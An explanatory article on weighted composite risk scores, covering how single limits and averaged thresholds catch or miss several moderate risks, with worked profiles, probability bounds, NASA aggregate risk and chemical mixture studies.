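# Weighted composite risk scores and the problem of several moderate risks

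## What is a weighted composite risk score, and what is it meant to catch?

A weighted composite risk score is a single number that summarizes several kinds of risk. An assessor scores each kind of risk separately, multiplies each score by a weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold. Hospital early warning scores are similar, and some frameworks for assessing AI systems also use this method. The composite is often used alongside a separate limit for each kind of risk. Its narrow purpose there is to catch cases where no single risk is severe but several are moderate.

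### The formula

Statisticians know the general tool as a composite indicator. Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2005), in *Tools for Composite Indicators Building*, define it as a mathematical combination of individual indicators that stand for different dimensions of one concept. Governments and international bodies mostly use such indicators to rank countries. The usual combination, as Munda and Nardo (2005) set out in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, is a weighted sum of variables that each run from zero to one, with weights that add up to one:

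S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

For risk, each x is a dimension score, a number from 0 (no risk) to 1 (worst) for one kind of risk. Each w is the weight of that dimension, and S is the composite score. Because the weights sum to 1, S is a weighted average, so it can't be higher than the highest dimension score or lower than the lowest.

Raw measurements are rarely on a scale from 0 to 1, so they have to be converted. A common method is to subtract the lowest value of a range and divide by the width of the range. On a range from 40 to 90 decibels, a noise level of 65 becomes (65 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.5. Other methods are to divide by the value of a reference case, or to assign fixed scores to categories such as "low" and "high". The choice of range matters, because the same noise would score only 0.25 if the range ended at 140 decibels. Some risks have no physical measurement, so a person or a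 panel has to score them by judgement.

The dimensions usually differ in kind, which affects what the composite means. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes formative from reflective measures. In a reflective measure, the components are interchangeable signs of one hidden quantity, much as several symptoms may point to one illness. In a formative measure, the components make up the concept, so leaving one out changes what the number measures. Most composite risk scores are formative. For example, privacy harm and financial harm are separate parts of the overall risk, so an assessor who drops privacy is measuring something else.

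Someone has to set the score levels that trigger action. The action may be a refusal, a redesign or just a closer look by a human reviewer. A single limit is the level at which one dimension score triggers action, whatever the others are. The composite threshold is the level at which S triggers action.

### Why separate limits are not enough

Single limits can be a usable rule on their own. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) applies one to a language model's answers to medical questions. Five language models, including the one that wrote the answers, score each answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm. If the median score for any kind of harm reaches 0.4, the answer counts as critical. Of 902 answers to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 121 were critical, most often because of wrong or missing information. The paper also computes a weighted composite,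 but uses it only for reporting and ranking, not to decide which answers are critical.

An answer that scores 0.39 on all seven harms is not critical under this rule, and the accompanying scale labels it "acceptable". An answer that scores 0.40 on epistemic harm (promoting pseudoscience, for example) and zero on everything else is critical. Epistemic harm has the smallest weight, 0.05, so the second answer's composite is 0.02, compared with 0.39 for the first. Treating the second answer as worse may be right if moderate harms of different kinds don't add up for the patient, but if they do, the rule stops the less harmful answer and passes the more harmful one.

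People who assess environmental damage call this "death by a thousand cuts". The *Cumulative Effects Factsheet* (2024), from a site of the Tsilhqot'in Nation in British Columbia, uses the phrase for cases where one project's impacts look small but are devastating when combined with everything else happening to the same environment. Assessors who consider projects one at a time can approve every one of them. The International Association for Impact Assessment traces the term "cumulative effects" in American practice to guidelines that the Council on Environmental Quality issued in 1973. The council's 1979 regulations recognised that cumulative impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". Canada has required federal assessments to consider cumulative effects since an act of 1992.

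Clemens (2000), a safety engineer, described the same trap in industrial hazard analysis. The analyst lists the hazards, judges the severity and probability of each, compares each risk with a tolerance level and calls for countermeasures for those above it. At the end, every risk on the list is acceptable. But the risks add up, and the list doesn't show their total, so the analyst and the manager may both conclude that the whole system is acceptable because each risk is.

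Clemens also pointed out that the method invites cheating. For example, the risk of "loss of a front wheel at highway speed, leading to a fatal crash" may be too high for a vehicle in rough use. An analyst who doesn't want to report this can go down a level and list the failure of a single wheel stud instead, which only shifts the load to the remaining studs. The wheel is still just as likely to come off, but no entry in the list exceeds the tolerance any more. So if a rule only sets limits on individual entries, its result can depend on how finely someone has divided the risk.

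NASA's official terminology distinguishes individual risk from aggregate risk. *Understanding Risk* (Skow, 2024) defines an individual risk as one scenario that leads to worse performance. Aggregate risk is the accumulated effect of all relevant scenarios on the probability of missing a target, with an allowance for risks that nobody has identified. The *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) separates scenarios that defeat an objective on their own, such as the loss of a crew, from those that defeat it only in sufficient numbers, such as cost risks. Suppose a project is 10 million dollars below its cost cap and faces five possible setbacks of 3 million each. The project would exceed the cap only if at least four of them occurred.

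Tightening the individual limits would not catch the five setbacks above. Each can use up only part of the margin, so it has no chance of breaking the cap by itself and passes however strict the limit is. The handbook's rule of thumb for tightening the limits is to divide the tolerable probability of missing the target by the number of significant risks, which past experience puts at about ten or fewer. A project that accepts a 10 per cent chance of missing its target and faces five significant risks would then allow each of them 2 per cent. Dezfuli and colleagues work through two realistic cost cases in which the rule holds up, but they warn that these do not prove it in general, and they require a parallel assessment of aggregate risk.

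This is good evidence that individual limits need a second check, but weaker evidence that the check should be a weighted average. NASA's aggregate risk is the probability of missing one defined target, calculated from scenarios that all threaten that target. A composite score averages numbers for different kinds of harm that may have no common unit, and any arbitrary choices in the scales and weights affect the score.

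Some people would rather not combine the numbers at all. Nardo and colleagues quote the economist Andrew Sharpe, who in 2004 divided the field into aggregators and non-aggregators. Non-aggregators want to stop at a good set of indicators, mainly because they regard the weights as arbitrary. That is possible when publishing a table of results, but someone who has to say yes or no to a case can't really avoid combining the scores, because checking each score only against its own limit is already a way of combining them. When all the limits are equal, the verdict depends only on the highest score.

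### What goes wrong with a composite alone

A weakness of weighted averages is that a large enough advantage on one variable can always make up for a disadvantage on others, which Munda and Nardo call compensability. The rate at which this happens is fixed. With equal weights, a rise of 0.1 on one dimension cancels a fall of 0.1 on another, wherever on the scale they happen. In an example from da Silva Vieira and colleagues, two countries both have a mean of 0.5, although one scores 0.5 on both indicators and the other scores 1.0 on one and 0.0 on the other.

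When low scores elsewhere hide a severe one in this way, the error is called masking. Nardo and colleagues list it among the standard drawbacks of composite indicators, which "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions". *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads bank statements and invoices, gives a short proof that a weighted average of two or more dimensions can rank two systems the wrong way round on a critical dimension, whatever positive weights are chosen. The paper scores quality, so high is good there, but the argument also works for risk scores. If one system has the worst possible score, 1, on the critical dimension and 0 on all the others, its composite equals the weight of that dimension, say 0.2. A second system that scores 0.3 on everything has a composite of 0.3, so the average ranks it as riskier,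 although it is far safer on the critical dimension. Such a pair always exists because every weight is below 1.

The paper concludes that a composite cannot certify a safety constraint by itself, and it proposes a rule with two parts. A system passes only if its aggregate quality reaches a minimum and its error rate on each critical item stays within a separate maximum. In terms of risk, the same design reads:

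Act if any dimension score reaches its single limit, or if S reaches the composite threshold.

The composite threshold has to be lower than the single limits to catch anything they miss. If they were all equal, the average could reach the threshold only when at least one score had reached its own limit, which would already have triggered action.

### Three profiles

For example, an assessor might score cases on five dimensions, each weighted 0.2. The assessor checks each dimension's score against a limit of 0.7 and the composite score against a threshold of 0.5.

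| Profile | Dimension scores | Composite score S | Does a score reach 0.7? | Does S reach 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.26 | Yes | No |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| C | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 | No | No |

Profile A has one severe score, but its composite is only about half of the threshold. An assessor who used only the composite would let it through, an error called masking. The single limit catches it. Profile B is 0.1 below the limit on every dimension, so only the composite catches it. Letting B through would be a missed joint moderate risk, a case in which every dimension score is below its single limit but the combination is unacceptable. Deciding what is unacceptable requires a judgement about the harms themselves, which no formula supplies.

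Lowering the single limit to 0.6 would catch both B and C without a composite. But it would also catch a case with one score of 0.65 and four zeros, whose composite is 0.13. That case is a false alarm if a lone moderate score is tolerable. The composite lets the assessor keep each single limit at the level where one score justifies action by itself.

Neither check catches profile C. Each of its three high scores exceeds every score in B, but B triggers action and C does not, because C's two scores of 0.1 pull its average down to 0.43. Low scores can compensate for moderate scores just as they can for severe ones.

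Part of the problem may be that the example treats the scores as exact. The paper on financial documents recommends comparing each limit with an upper confidence bound, a deliberately pessimistic reading of the measured error rate. If the scores in C were uncertain by 0.05, a pessimistic reading would put three of them at 0.70, and the single limit would catch the case. This works only because C is so close to the limit. A case with three scores of 0.6 and two of 0.1 has the same pattern, with a composite of 0.40, and would still pass.

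The verdict on C has some support. C is worse than B by 0.05 on three dimensions and better by 0.5 on two, so it is much milder if harms of different kinds trade off one for one. But the three moderate harms may fall on the same people or make one another worse, and then the absence of two other kinds of harm is little comfort to those people. This leaves open whether the assessor should have acted on profile C and, if so, by what rule.

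## Which cases does the composite catch, and which still slip through?

When individual dimensions also have their own limits, a composite only matters for cases that stay within all of those limits. How many of these cases it catches depends mainly on how far the composite threshold is below the limits and how many dimensions are averaged.

### Why the threshold has to be below the limits

A weighted average never exceeds its largest component. Let M be the highest dimension score in a case. No score is above M and no weight is negative, so replacing every score by M can't lower the sum:

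S = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≤ w₁M + … + wₙM = M

The last step holds because the weights sum to 1. If all dimensions have the same limit L and a case passes on every one, then M is below L, and so is S. A composite threshold T at or above L therefore catches no cases that the individual limits miss.

If the limits differ, a case that passes all of them can have a composite score no higher than their weighted average. For three equally weighted dimensions with limits of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, that ceiling is 0.7. A composite threshold of 0.7 would catch no additional cases, although it is well below the 0.9 limit.

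Switching to another kind of average doesn't solve this problem. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, calls a function internal if its result always lies between the lowest and highest inputs, and credits Cauchy with defining means this way in 1821. *On the formal definition of average function for interval data* (2026) restates that a function is internal if raising a score never lowers the result and if equal scores give back the same score. The proof above needs only those two conditions, so it also covers geometric means and many others. A plain total is not internal, since five scores of 0.3 add up to 1.5, but it needs a threshold on its own scale.

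*A comprehensive review of water quality indices for lotic and lentic ecosystems* describes two ways an index can disagree with its parts. "Ambiguity" means that the index exceeds its limit although no single parameter does, and "eclipsing" means that a parameter exceeds its limit although the index does not. The review lists both as distortions. In risk assessment, eclipsing is masking, but ambiguity is the intended result, because the composite is meant to flag cases where several moderate risks add up to a high one.

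### How large a corner the composite cuts off

With two equally weighted dimensions, every case is a point in a square, with one score on each axis. Cases that pass a limit of 0.7 on each score fall in a smaller square with an area of 0.49. The composite reaches its threshold of 0.5 where the two scores add up to 1, which is a diagonal line across the smaller square. It catches the cases in the corner beyond that line, where both scores are highest. This corner is a right-angled triangle with two sides of 0.4 and an area of 0.08, or 16 per cent of the smaller square.

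For more dimensions it is easier to measure how far each score falls short of the limit, as a fraction of the limit: u = 1 − x/L. The composite reaches T when these shortfalls add up to no more than s = n(1 − T/L). If the scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and the limit, the share of allowed cases that the composite catches is the volume of one corner of an n-dimensional cube with sides of 1:

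share = [sⁿ − n(s − 1)ⁿ + (n(n − 1)/2)(s − 2)ⁿ − …] / n!

The sum stops before the number in round brackets becomes negative. The first term is the volume of a simplex, the many-dimensional counterpart of the triangle. When s is above 1, the simplex sticks out of the cube, and the later terms correct for that.

For five dimensions, s is 5 × (1 − 0.5/0.7) = 1.43. The simplex has a volume of 1.43⁵/120, or 4.96 per cent of the cube. Five of its corners stick out of the cube, and subtracting their total volume of 0.06 per cent leaves 4.9 per cent inside. For ten dimensions, the figure is 0.9 per cent. In *Slices, slabs, and sections of the unit hypercube*, Marichal and Mossinghoff (2008) prove the general formula for any non-zero weights by the same subtraction, and note that George Pólya studied a special case in his 1912 dissertation.

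The share depends only on the number of dimensions, the weights and the ratio of threshold to limit. With equal weights and limits of 0.7, it comes out as follows:

| Composite threshold | 2 dimensions | 5 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.1% | 0.15% | 0.001% |
| 0.50 | 16.3% | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.45 | 25.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| 0.40 | 36.7% | 29.5% | 22.0% |
| 0.35 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

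The share of cases caught shrinks as dimensions are added because high and low scores tend to cancel in an average. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.7 have a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of about 0.20. The average of n independent scores has the same mean, but its standard deviation is 0.20/√n, or 0.14 for two dimensions, 0.09 for five and 0.06 for ten. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore about one standard deviation above the mean with two dimensions, 1.7 with five and 2.3 with ten. A framework that expands from five dimensions to ten and keeps its threshold at 0.5 loses most of the extra cases the composite caught. To catch the same 16 per cent as with two dimensions, it would have to lower the threshold to about 0.41.

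Positive correlation between the scores counteracts this by making their average vary more. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average is 0.20 × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n). For ten dimensions with a correlation of 0.5 this is 0.15, slightly more than for two independent dimensions. In a simple model, one common cause gives all ten dimensions the same score in half of the cases, and the scores are independent in the other half. The correlation between any two scores is then 0.5, and the composite catches 15 per cent of the allowed cases, compared with 0.9 per cent when all scores are independent. If all scores were always equal, it would catch the cases scoring between 0.5 and 0.7, which are 29 per cent of the allowed cases.

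Risk scores probably often rise together, for instance when one careless organisation causes several kinds of harm, and the composite then catches more cases than the table suggests. The even spread is also a convenient assumption. If scores were independent and evenly spread from 0 to 1, ten limits of 0.7 would already stop 97 per cent of all cases, so many that nobody would run such a system. The percentages measure regions of possible scores and don't predict how often real cases fall there.

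### How many moderate scores it takes

The other way to see what slips through is to count. Take a case where some dimensions score just under the limit L and all the others score zero. If the first group has a combined weight of W, the composite is just under W × L. It can reach the threshold only if

W > T / L

With a threshold of 0.5 and a limit of 0.7, the composite catches several moderate risks only if their combined weight exceeds 0.71. If the dimensions are equally weighted, three of five have a combined weight of 0.6 and seven of ten have 0.7, so the composite misses both. It can catch four of five or eight of ten, but only if those scores average at least 0.625.

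The remaining scores are rarely all zero. If they all equal b, the condition becomes W > (T − b)/(L − b). In profile C, with three scores of 0.65 and two of 0.1, b is 0.1 and the required weight falls from 0.71 to 0.67. The three moderate dimensions have a combined weight of 0.6, so the composite misses the case. It would still miss the case if all three scores rose to just under 0.7, because the composite would be just under 0.46.

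But raising the two *low* scores from 0.1 to 0.28 would push the composite over 0.5. So the decision on profile C can depend on small differences in risks that nobody is worried about, while the three scores that look worrying can rise to their limits without changing it.

Statisticians have studied a similar gap in tests for a real effect among many noisy measurements. A sum-type test adds up the evidence from all the measurements, while a max-type test uses only the largest. *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) explains that sum-type tests work well when many effects are present and max-type tests when there are only a few. Because it is often hard to know in advance which situation applies, Feng, Jiang and colleagues combine the two tests, and the combination performs well in both situations in their simulations.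 This supports using both a composite and single limits, at least when an assessor doesn't know whether the risk will be concentrated or spread out.

The combination still misses some patterns. Kock and Preinerstorfer (2021), in *Consistency of p-norm based tests in high dimensions*, construct one with too few effects for a sum of squares to detect and effects too weak for a maximum to detect. With a million measurements, their formula gives 73 effects of about two standard deviations each. The largest value expected from chance alone is around five standard deviations, so the maximum shows nothing unusual. The effects add about 290 to a sum of squares that fluctuates by about 1,400 by chance. As the number of measurements grows, each test's probability of raising an alarm approaches its false-alarm rate, and combining the two doesn't help. Tests that raise the measurements to a fixed power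 above 2 before adding them do eventually detect the pattern.

Profile C follows the same pattern, with too few moderate scores for the average to catch it and none high enough to trigger a limit. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because it concerns noise and an ever-growing number of measurements, and Profile C has only five scores, all known. The theorem does show that adding a second check can still leave cases that neither check catches.

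### When one severe score hides

The opposite error is masking, where low scores on other dimensions hide a severe risk on one. If one dimension has the maximum score of 1 and all others score zero, the composite equals that dimension's weight. A dimension whose weight is below the composite threshold therefore can't trigger the composite alone, even at its maximum score. With five equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, a maximum score on one dimension triggers the composite only if the other four average at least 0.375.

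*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) measures this in scoring rubrics, which award points for meeting a list of criteria. The measure is the largest share of the full score that a response can keep after failing one criterion that a panel of experts considers essential and meeting all the others. If all weights are positive, this share is one minus the smallest weight among the essential criteria. For example, a response could fail an essential criterion with a weight of 0.05 and still score 95 per cent.

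A threshold low enough to make the single limits unnecessary would flag almost every case. For a maximum score on any one dimension to trigger the composite on its own, the threshold can't be higher than the smallest weight, which is at most 0.2 with five dimensions. Under the same assumptions as in the table, a threshold of 0.2 would also flag 95 per cent of the cases that limits of 0.7 allow.

Masking can change the decision as well as the ranking. The masking proof in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* shows that a system with one maximum score can get a better composite than a system with the same moderate score on every dimension. If that moderate score reaches the composite threshold but the weight of the critical dimension does not, the uniformly moderate system fails and the one with the severe risk passes.

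The proof doesn't show that the system with the severe risk is worse overall. The other system might score 0.6 on five kinds of harm, and some people would prefer the single severe risk.

The paper advises using the composite to rank systems only after confirming that they meet the critical limits, and says a composite "should not determine feasibility". Its acceptance rule also includes a minimum aggregate score. This is consistent with the advice if the composite can reject a system that met the limits but cannot make a system that failed them acceptable. The composite also has to work this way to catch several moderate risks occurring together.

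### What a lower threshold costs in false alarms

The obvious way to catch profile C is to lower the composite threshold to 0.43, its exact composite score. Measuring the drawbacks of that change requires deciding which cases should be caught. For illustration, a case is unacceptable here if at least three of its five scores are 0.6 or higher, as in profiles B and C. Among 10,000 cases that pass limits of 0.7, with independent and evenly spread scores, 233 are unacceptable by this definition.

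| Additional check | Cases flagged | Unacceptable cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite threshold of 0.50 | 490 | 142 | 348 |
| Composite threshold of 0.43 | 1,936 | 220 | 1,716 |
| Every single limit lowered to 0.60 | 5,373 | 233 | 5,140 |

Lowering the composite threshold catches 78 more unacceptable cases and adds 1,368 false alarms, or about 18 for each additional catch. It still misses 13 unacceptable cases, such as one with three scores of 0.6 and two of 0.1. Lower single limits miss no unacceptable cases but produce three times as many false alarms as the lower composite threshold, so the composite is a useful compromise in this example. These numbers depend heavily on how "unacceptable" is defined. For example, a case with five scores of 0.55 counts as a false alarm here, but many assessors would want to know about it.

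Running a second check also adds false alarms. *Inverse Norm Weighted Maxsum Test for High Dimensional Location Parameters* (2025) accounts for this in a combined sum-and-maximum test by running each part at half the permitted false-alarm rate, for example 2.5 per cent each when the overall limit is 5 per cent. The combined test is then at least as likely to detect a real effect as either part alone at that stricter setting. A risk assessor could similarly raise the limits on individual scores slightly when adding a composite, provided that a single score at the old limit is tolerable on its own.

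Factory engineers track measurements on control charts, which signal when a value strays too far from normal. Keeping a separate chart for each measurement can produce false signals, as the textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* discusses. With the usual limits of three standard deviations, a normally distributed value crosses the line by chance 0.27 per cent of the time, so at least one of ten independent charts gives a false signal 2.7 per cent of the time. According to *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025), a single chart for all the measurements detects faults better and prevents false alarms because it accounts for the relationships between them.

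This advantage doesn't carry over to a weighted average. The most common joint chart uses Hotelling's T², which measures how unusual a combination is, given how the measurements normally vary together. If two measurements have a correlation of 0.8 and both are two standard deviations high, T² is only 4.4. If one is two standard deviations high and the other is two low, T² is 40. By contrast, a composite with equal weights rises in the first case and stays at its normal level in the second. A risk assessor is looking for harmful combinations, which aren't necessarily the unusual ones that T² detects.

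Whether the extra false alarms are worth it depends on what happens to a flagged case. If a person reviews it, the paper on document recognition offers a simple rule. It is about the fields that software reads from a document, but the reasoning is general. Review has a lower expected loss than immediate acceptance if

p > r + c / D

where p is the probability that the item is wrong, r the probability that an error remains after review, c the cost of the review and D the loss that an error causes. In the example above, 29 per cent of the cases flagged at 0.50 are unacceptable. Of the 1,446 additional cases flagged at 0.43, only 5.4 per cent are. If one reviewed case in a hundred still ends in an error, reviewing these additional cases pays only when a review costs less than 4.4 per cent of the loss from a missed case. That may be an easy test to pass for a medical product and a hard one for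 a customer-service tool.

Review capacity can limit how low the threshold goes before cost does. In this example, a team that can review one in ten of the cases that pass the limits could not set the threshold below about 0.47, so profile C would still slip through. The paper treats capacity as a fixed constraint when choosing a threshold. If no threshold satisfies both the capacity and the error limits, the system doesn't qualify for automatic processing, and the paper warns against relaxing the threshold after seeing the test errors.

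## Why can the average stay low while the total harm grows?

Two scores of 0.1 keep profile C below the composite threshold. This is reasonable if all five scores measure the same risk, because the two low scores are then a good reason to doubt the three moderate ones. But if each score measures a different risk, the two low scores don't reduce the other three risks.

### Repeated readings and separate harms

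Suppose five reviewers each score the privacy risk of the same product. The true risk is 0.6, and each reviewer is typically off by about 0.1. If the errors are independent, the average of the five scores is typically off by only 0.1/√5, or about 0.045, because scores that are too high partly cancel scores that are too low. A sixth reviewer who also gives 0.6 leaves the average unchanged, which is correct, since the product hasn't become riskier. Adding the scores would give 3.0 for five reviewers and 3.6 for six. Averaging can't remove an error that all the reviewers share, for instance because the manufacturer misled them.

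Separate harms are more like fees, which add up. Someone who pays five fees of 60 pounds pays 300 pounds in total. A sixth fee of 10 pounds lowers the average fee to about 52 pounds but raises the total to 310 pounds.

The dimensions of most composite risk scores measure separate harms that add up, rather than repeated measurements of one quantity. An average can still work as long as the list of dimensions doesn't change. With five equally weighted dimensions, the composite score is the total divided by five, so a composite threshold of 0.5 is the same rule as a threshold of 2.5 on the total. The two rules can give different results only when the number of dimensions changes and the thresholds do not.

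Some lists of risks mix separate harms with overlapping ones. A framework might score "data leaks" and "loss of confidentiality" separately, although most events that cause one also cause the other. Adding the scores then counts much of the same harm twice, and averaging them gives that harm twice the weight of any other. One way to check for overlap is to ask whether a fix could remove one problem and leave the other in place.

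### How extra dimensions dilute the composite

If the assessor adds five more dimensions to profile B and the case scores 0.1 on each, its composite falls from 0.60 to (5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.1)/10 = 0.35. The case now passes, although nothing about it has become safer and its total has risen from 3.0 to 3.5.

Ten dimensions are more than it takes. With one extra score of 0.1 the composite is 0.52, and with two it is 0.46, so two additions are enough to let profile B through. In general, if a new dimension has a score of b and receives a share v of the total weight, the composite changes from S to

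S′ = (1 − v)S + vb

This is lower than S whenever b is lower than S. Giving the new dimensions little weight reduces the dilution but doesn't prevent it. If the five additions to profile B had a combined weight of 0.1, the composite would be 0.55.

Dilution can happen without bad intent. A team that wants to be thorough may add kinds of risk that rarely apply, and score them as zero when they don't. But anyone who wants a case to pass can also dilute its score deliberately, just by proposing extra kinds of risk on which the case scores low.

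The same weakness can also raise the composite. If an assessor splits each of the three moderate dimensions in profile C into two, and each half keeps the score of 0.65, the case has six scores of 0.65 and two of 0.1. With equal weights, its composite rises from 0.43 to 0.51, so it no longer passes. Whether profile C passes can therefore depend on how finely someone has divided the list. Clemens's analyst also used finer division to get a wheel past a limit on individual hazards.

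A fixed threshold on the total prevents dilution, because an extra score can never lower a total. With ten dimensions, a threshold of 2.5 on the total corresponds to a composite threshold of 0.25, and the extended profile B exceeds it. The drawback is that trivial scores add up, so twenty-five scores of 0.1 also reach 2.5. That total is a real warning if 0.1 stands for a small but definite harm, but it mostly reflects the length of the list if assessors give 0.1 to anything they can't rule out.

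### When the scores are probabilities

The gap between average and total is easiest to measure when each score is the probability that a particular harm occurs. For n harms with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

(p₁ + … + pₙ)/n ≤ largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one harm) ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ

The weighted average can't exceed the largest probability, as shown earlier. The probability of at least one harm can't be lower than the largest probability, because at least one harm occurs whenever the most likely one does. It also can't exceed the sum of the probabilities, a result known as Boole's inequality, because the sum counts an outcome once for each harm that occurs in it, while the probability of at least one harm counts it only once.

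The average is the probability that a harm picked at random from the list will occur, and the sum is the expected number of harms. Neither is the probability that at least one harm will occur.

If ten hazards each have a probability of 5 per cent, the average and the largest probability are both 5 per cent, and the sum is 50 per cent. The chance of at least one harm must be between 5 and 50 per cent. If the hazards are independent, the chance that none occurs is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 40 per cent. That chance rises to 64 per cent with twenty such hazards and 92 per cent with fifty, while the average stays at 5 per cent.

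For rare, independent harms, the sum of their probabilities is almost exactly the chance that at least one occurs, because two rarely occur together. For example, ten hazards at 0.5 per cent each have a sum of 5 per cent and a 4.9 per cent chance of at least one harm.

Boole's inequality also explains when NASA's rule of thumb is safe. If any one of five risks would make a project miss its target, and each has a probability of at most 2 per cent, the project's chance of missing the target can't exceed 10 per cent, however the risks are related. The inequality doesn't guarantee this for cost overruns that exceed the budget only when added together, because no single overrun is a failure.

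Most dimension scores are not probabilities. A score of 0.6 may just mean "somewhat worse than the middle of the scale", so a chance of harm calculated from it would be a precise number with no basis. When the scores are probabilities, dilution lowers the composite even though the chance of harm rises. If profile B's five harms each had an independent 60 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 99.0 per cent. Adding the five extra harms, each at 10 per cent, would raise that chance to 99.4 per cent but lower the composite from 0.60 to 0.35.

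### How dependence between hazards changes the risk

The 40 per cent figure depends on the ten hazards being independent. The table compares independence with three other possibilities. In all four cases, each hazard has a probability of 5 per cent and the expected number of harms is 0.5.

| Relation between the ten hazards | At least one | Three or more | Five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No two can occur together | 50% | 0% | 0% |
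| Independent | 40% | 1.2% | 0.006% |
| Partly shared cause | 26% | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| All occur together or not at all | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The third row assumes that one organisation in ten is careless. Each hazard has a probability of 32 per cent in a careless organisation and 2 per cent in the others, so the average is 5 per cent. If an assessor can't tell which kind of organisation this is, the chance of at least one harm is 26 per cent. That is lower than if the hazards were independent, but the chance of five or more harms is almost 300 times as high.

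A shared cause concentrates the harms in fewer cases, so more cases have none. This helps if a single harm is already a disaster. But it makes the outcome worse if people can cope with one or two harms but not with five, which is when several moderate risks together matter most.

For example, the earlier project exceeds its cost cap only if at least four of five setbacks of 3 million dollars occur. If each setback has a probability of 20 per cent and they are independent, the chance of exceeding the cap is 0.7 per cent. If a single event, such as the bankruptcy of a supplier, would cause all five, the chance is 20 per cent. The average probability of a setback and the expected cost of 3 million dollars are the same in both cases.

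An assessor cannot work out how likely several harms are to occur together from only the average or sum of their individual probabilities. The assessor also needs information about what causes the harms.

### Mixtures of chemicals

Toxicologists can test whether small harms add up by measuring the effect of each chemical alone, predicting the effect of a mixture and then testing the mixture.

Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "Nothing"*, tested a mixture of eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone estrogen, including bisphenol A, parabens and the plant compound genistein. They used a standard test with yeast cells genetically modified to respond to estrogenic substances. The mixture had a substantial effect, even though each chemical was well below both its no-observed-effect concentration (the highest level at which a test detects no significant effect) and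 the level that produces 1 per cent of the maximum effect. They adjusted the proportions for potency so that no chemical dominated.

The team compared this result with several predictions. The most important two come from different ideas about how chemicals combine.

Concentration addition treats the chemicals as stronger or weaker versions of one another. If 10 units of one chemical produce half of the maximum effect and 100 units of another do the same, then 5 units of the first and 50 of the second should together produce that effect too. Each supplies half of the required dose. In general, a mixture with concentrations cᵢ produces a given effect when

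c₁/E₁ + c₂/E₂ + … + cₙ/Eₙ = 1

where Eᵢ is the concentration at which chemical i produces that effect alone.

Independent action assumes that the chemicals work through unrelated mechanisms. It combines their separate effects e₁ to eₙ in the same way as the probabilities of independent events:

combined effect = 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

The two models can predict very different combined effects. For example, eight chemicals might have the same response curve, d²/(1 + d²), where d is the dose as a fraction of the dose that produces half of the maximum effect. At a dose of 0.1, each chemical alone produces 1 per cent of the maximum effect. Independent action predicts a combined effect of 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8 per cent. Concentration addition sums the doses to 0.8 and predicts an effect of 0.64/1.64, or 39 per cent.

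In the experiment, concentration addition predicted the measured effects very well, but independent action clearly underestimated them. Silva and colleagues also added up the separate effects, and that prediction was too low as well.

This doesn't contradict Boole's inequality, which says that the chance of at least one harm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. The inequality uses each harm's probability in the situation the assessor is judging, where all eight chemicals are present, but the separate effects came from tests of each chemical alone. A dose that does almost nothing by itself can do much more when other chemicals have already pushed the cell partway up a steep response curve.

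If someone divided one dose of a chemical into eight portions and gave each a different name, the "mixture" would still have the effect of the whole dose. Adding up the separate effects of the eight portions would give the wrong answer unless the effect rose in proportion to the dose.

Whether concentration addition predicts more than the sum of the separate effects depends on the shape of the dose-response curve. If the response is a straight line from zero, the two are equal, and if the curve is steepest at the start, concentration addition predicts less. The hidden danger from many small doses is greatest when the response starts slowly and then accelerates. The extreme case is a threshold below which a dose has no effect. Independent action then predicts that any number of doses, each below the threshold, will be harmless together, while concentration addition predicts that enough of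 them will have an effect.

Yeast cells are much simpler than animals, which absorb, distribute and break down chemicals before the chemicals reach the cells they affect. Brian, Harris and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture*, therefore ran a similar test on live fathead minnows. They exposed the fish for two weeks to five estrogenic chemicals, including a natural hormone, a synthetic one and bisphenol A, then measured how much of an egg yolk protein the males had produced. Males normally make little of this protein, so it is a sensitive sign of estrogen exposure.

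In the main experiment, the researchers combined the five chemicals in equally potent amounts and diluted the mixture to six different strengths. The response did not deviate from what concentration addition predicted. In another experiment, they gave fish each chemical at one-fifth of the concentration that produces half of the maximum response. None of the chemicals had a statistically significant effect alone. Concentration addition predicted that the mixture would produce half of the maximum response, because the five one-fifth doses add up to one full dose, and the result was consistent with this prediction.

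A test on a small group of fish can easily miss a small effect, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that there was none. On the illustrative curve above, a dose of one-fifth would produce an effect of about 4 per cent. This helps explain the result, which still matters for regulation because many safety limits start from tests of the same kind. If eight chemicals each pass a test that can't detect a small effect, the tests don't show that all eight are safe together.

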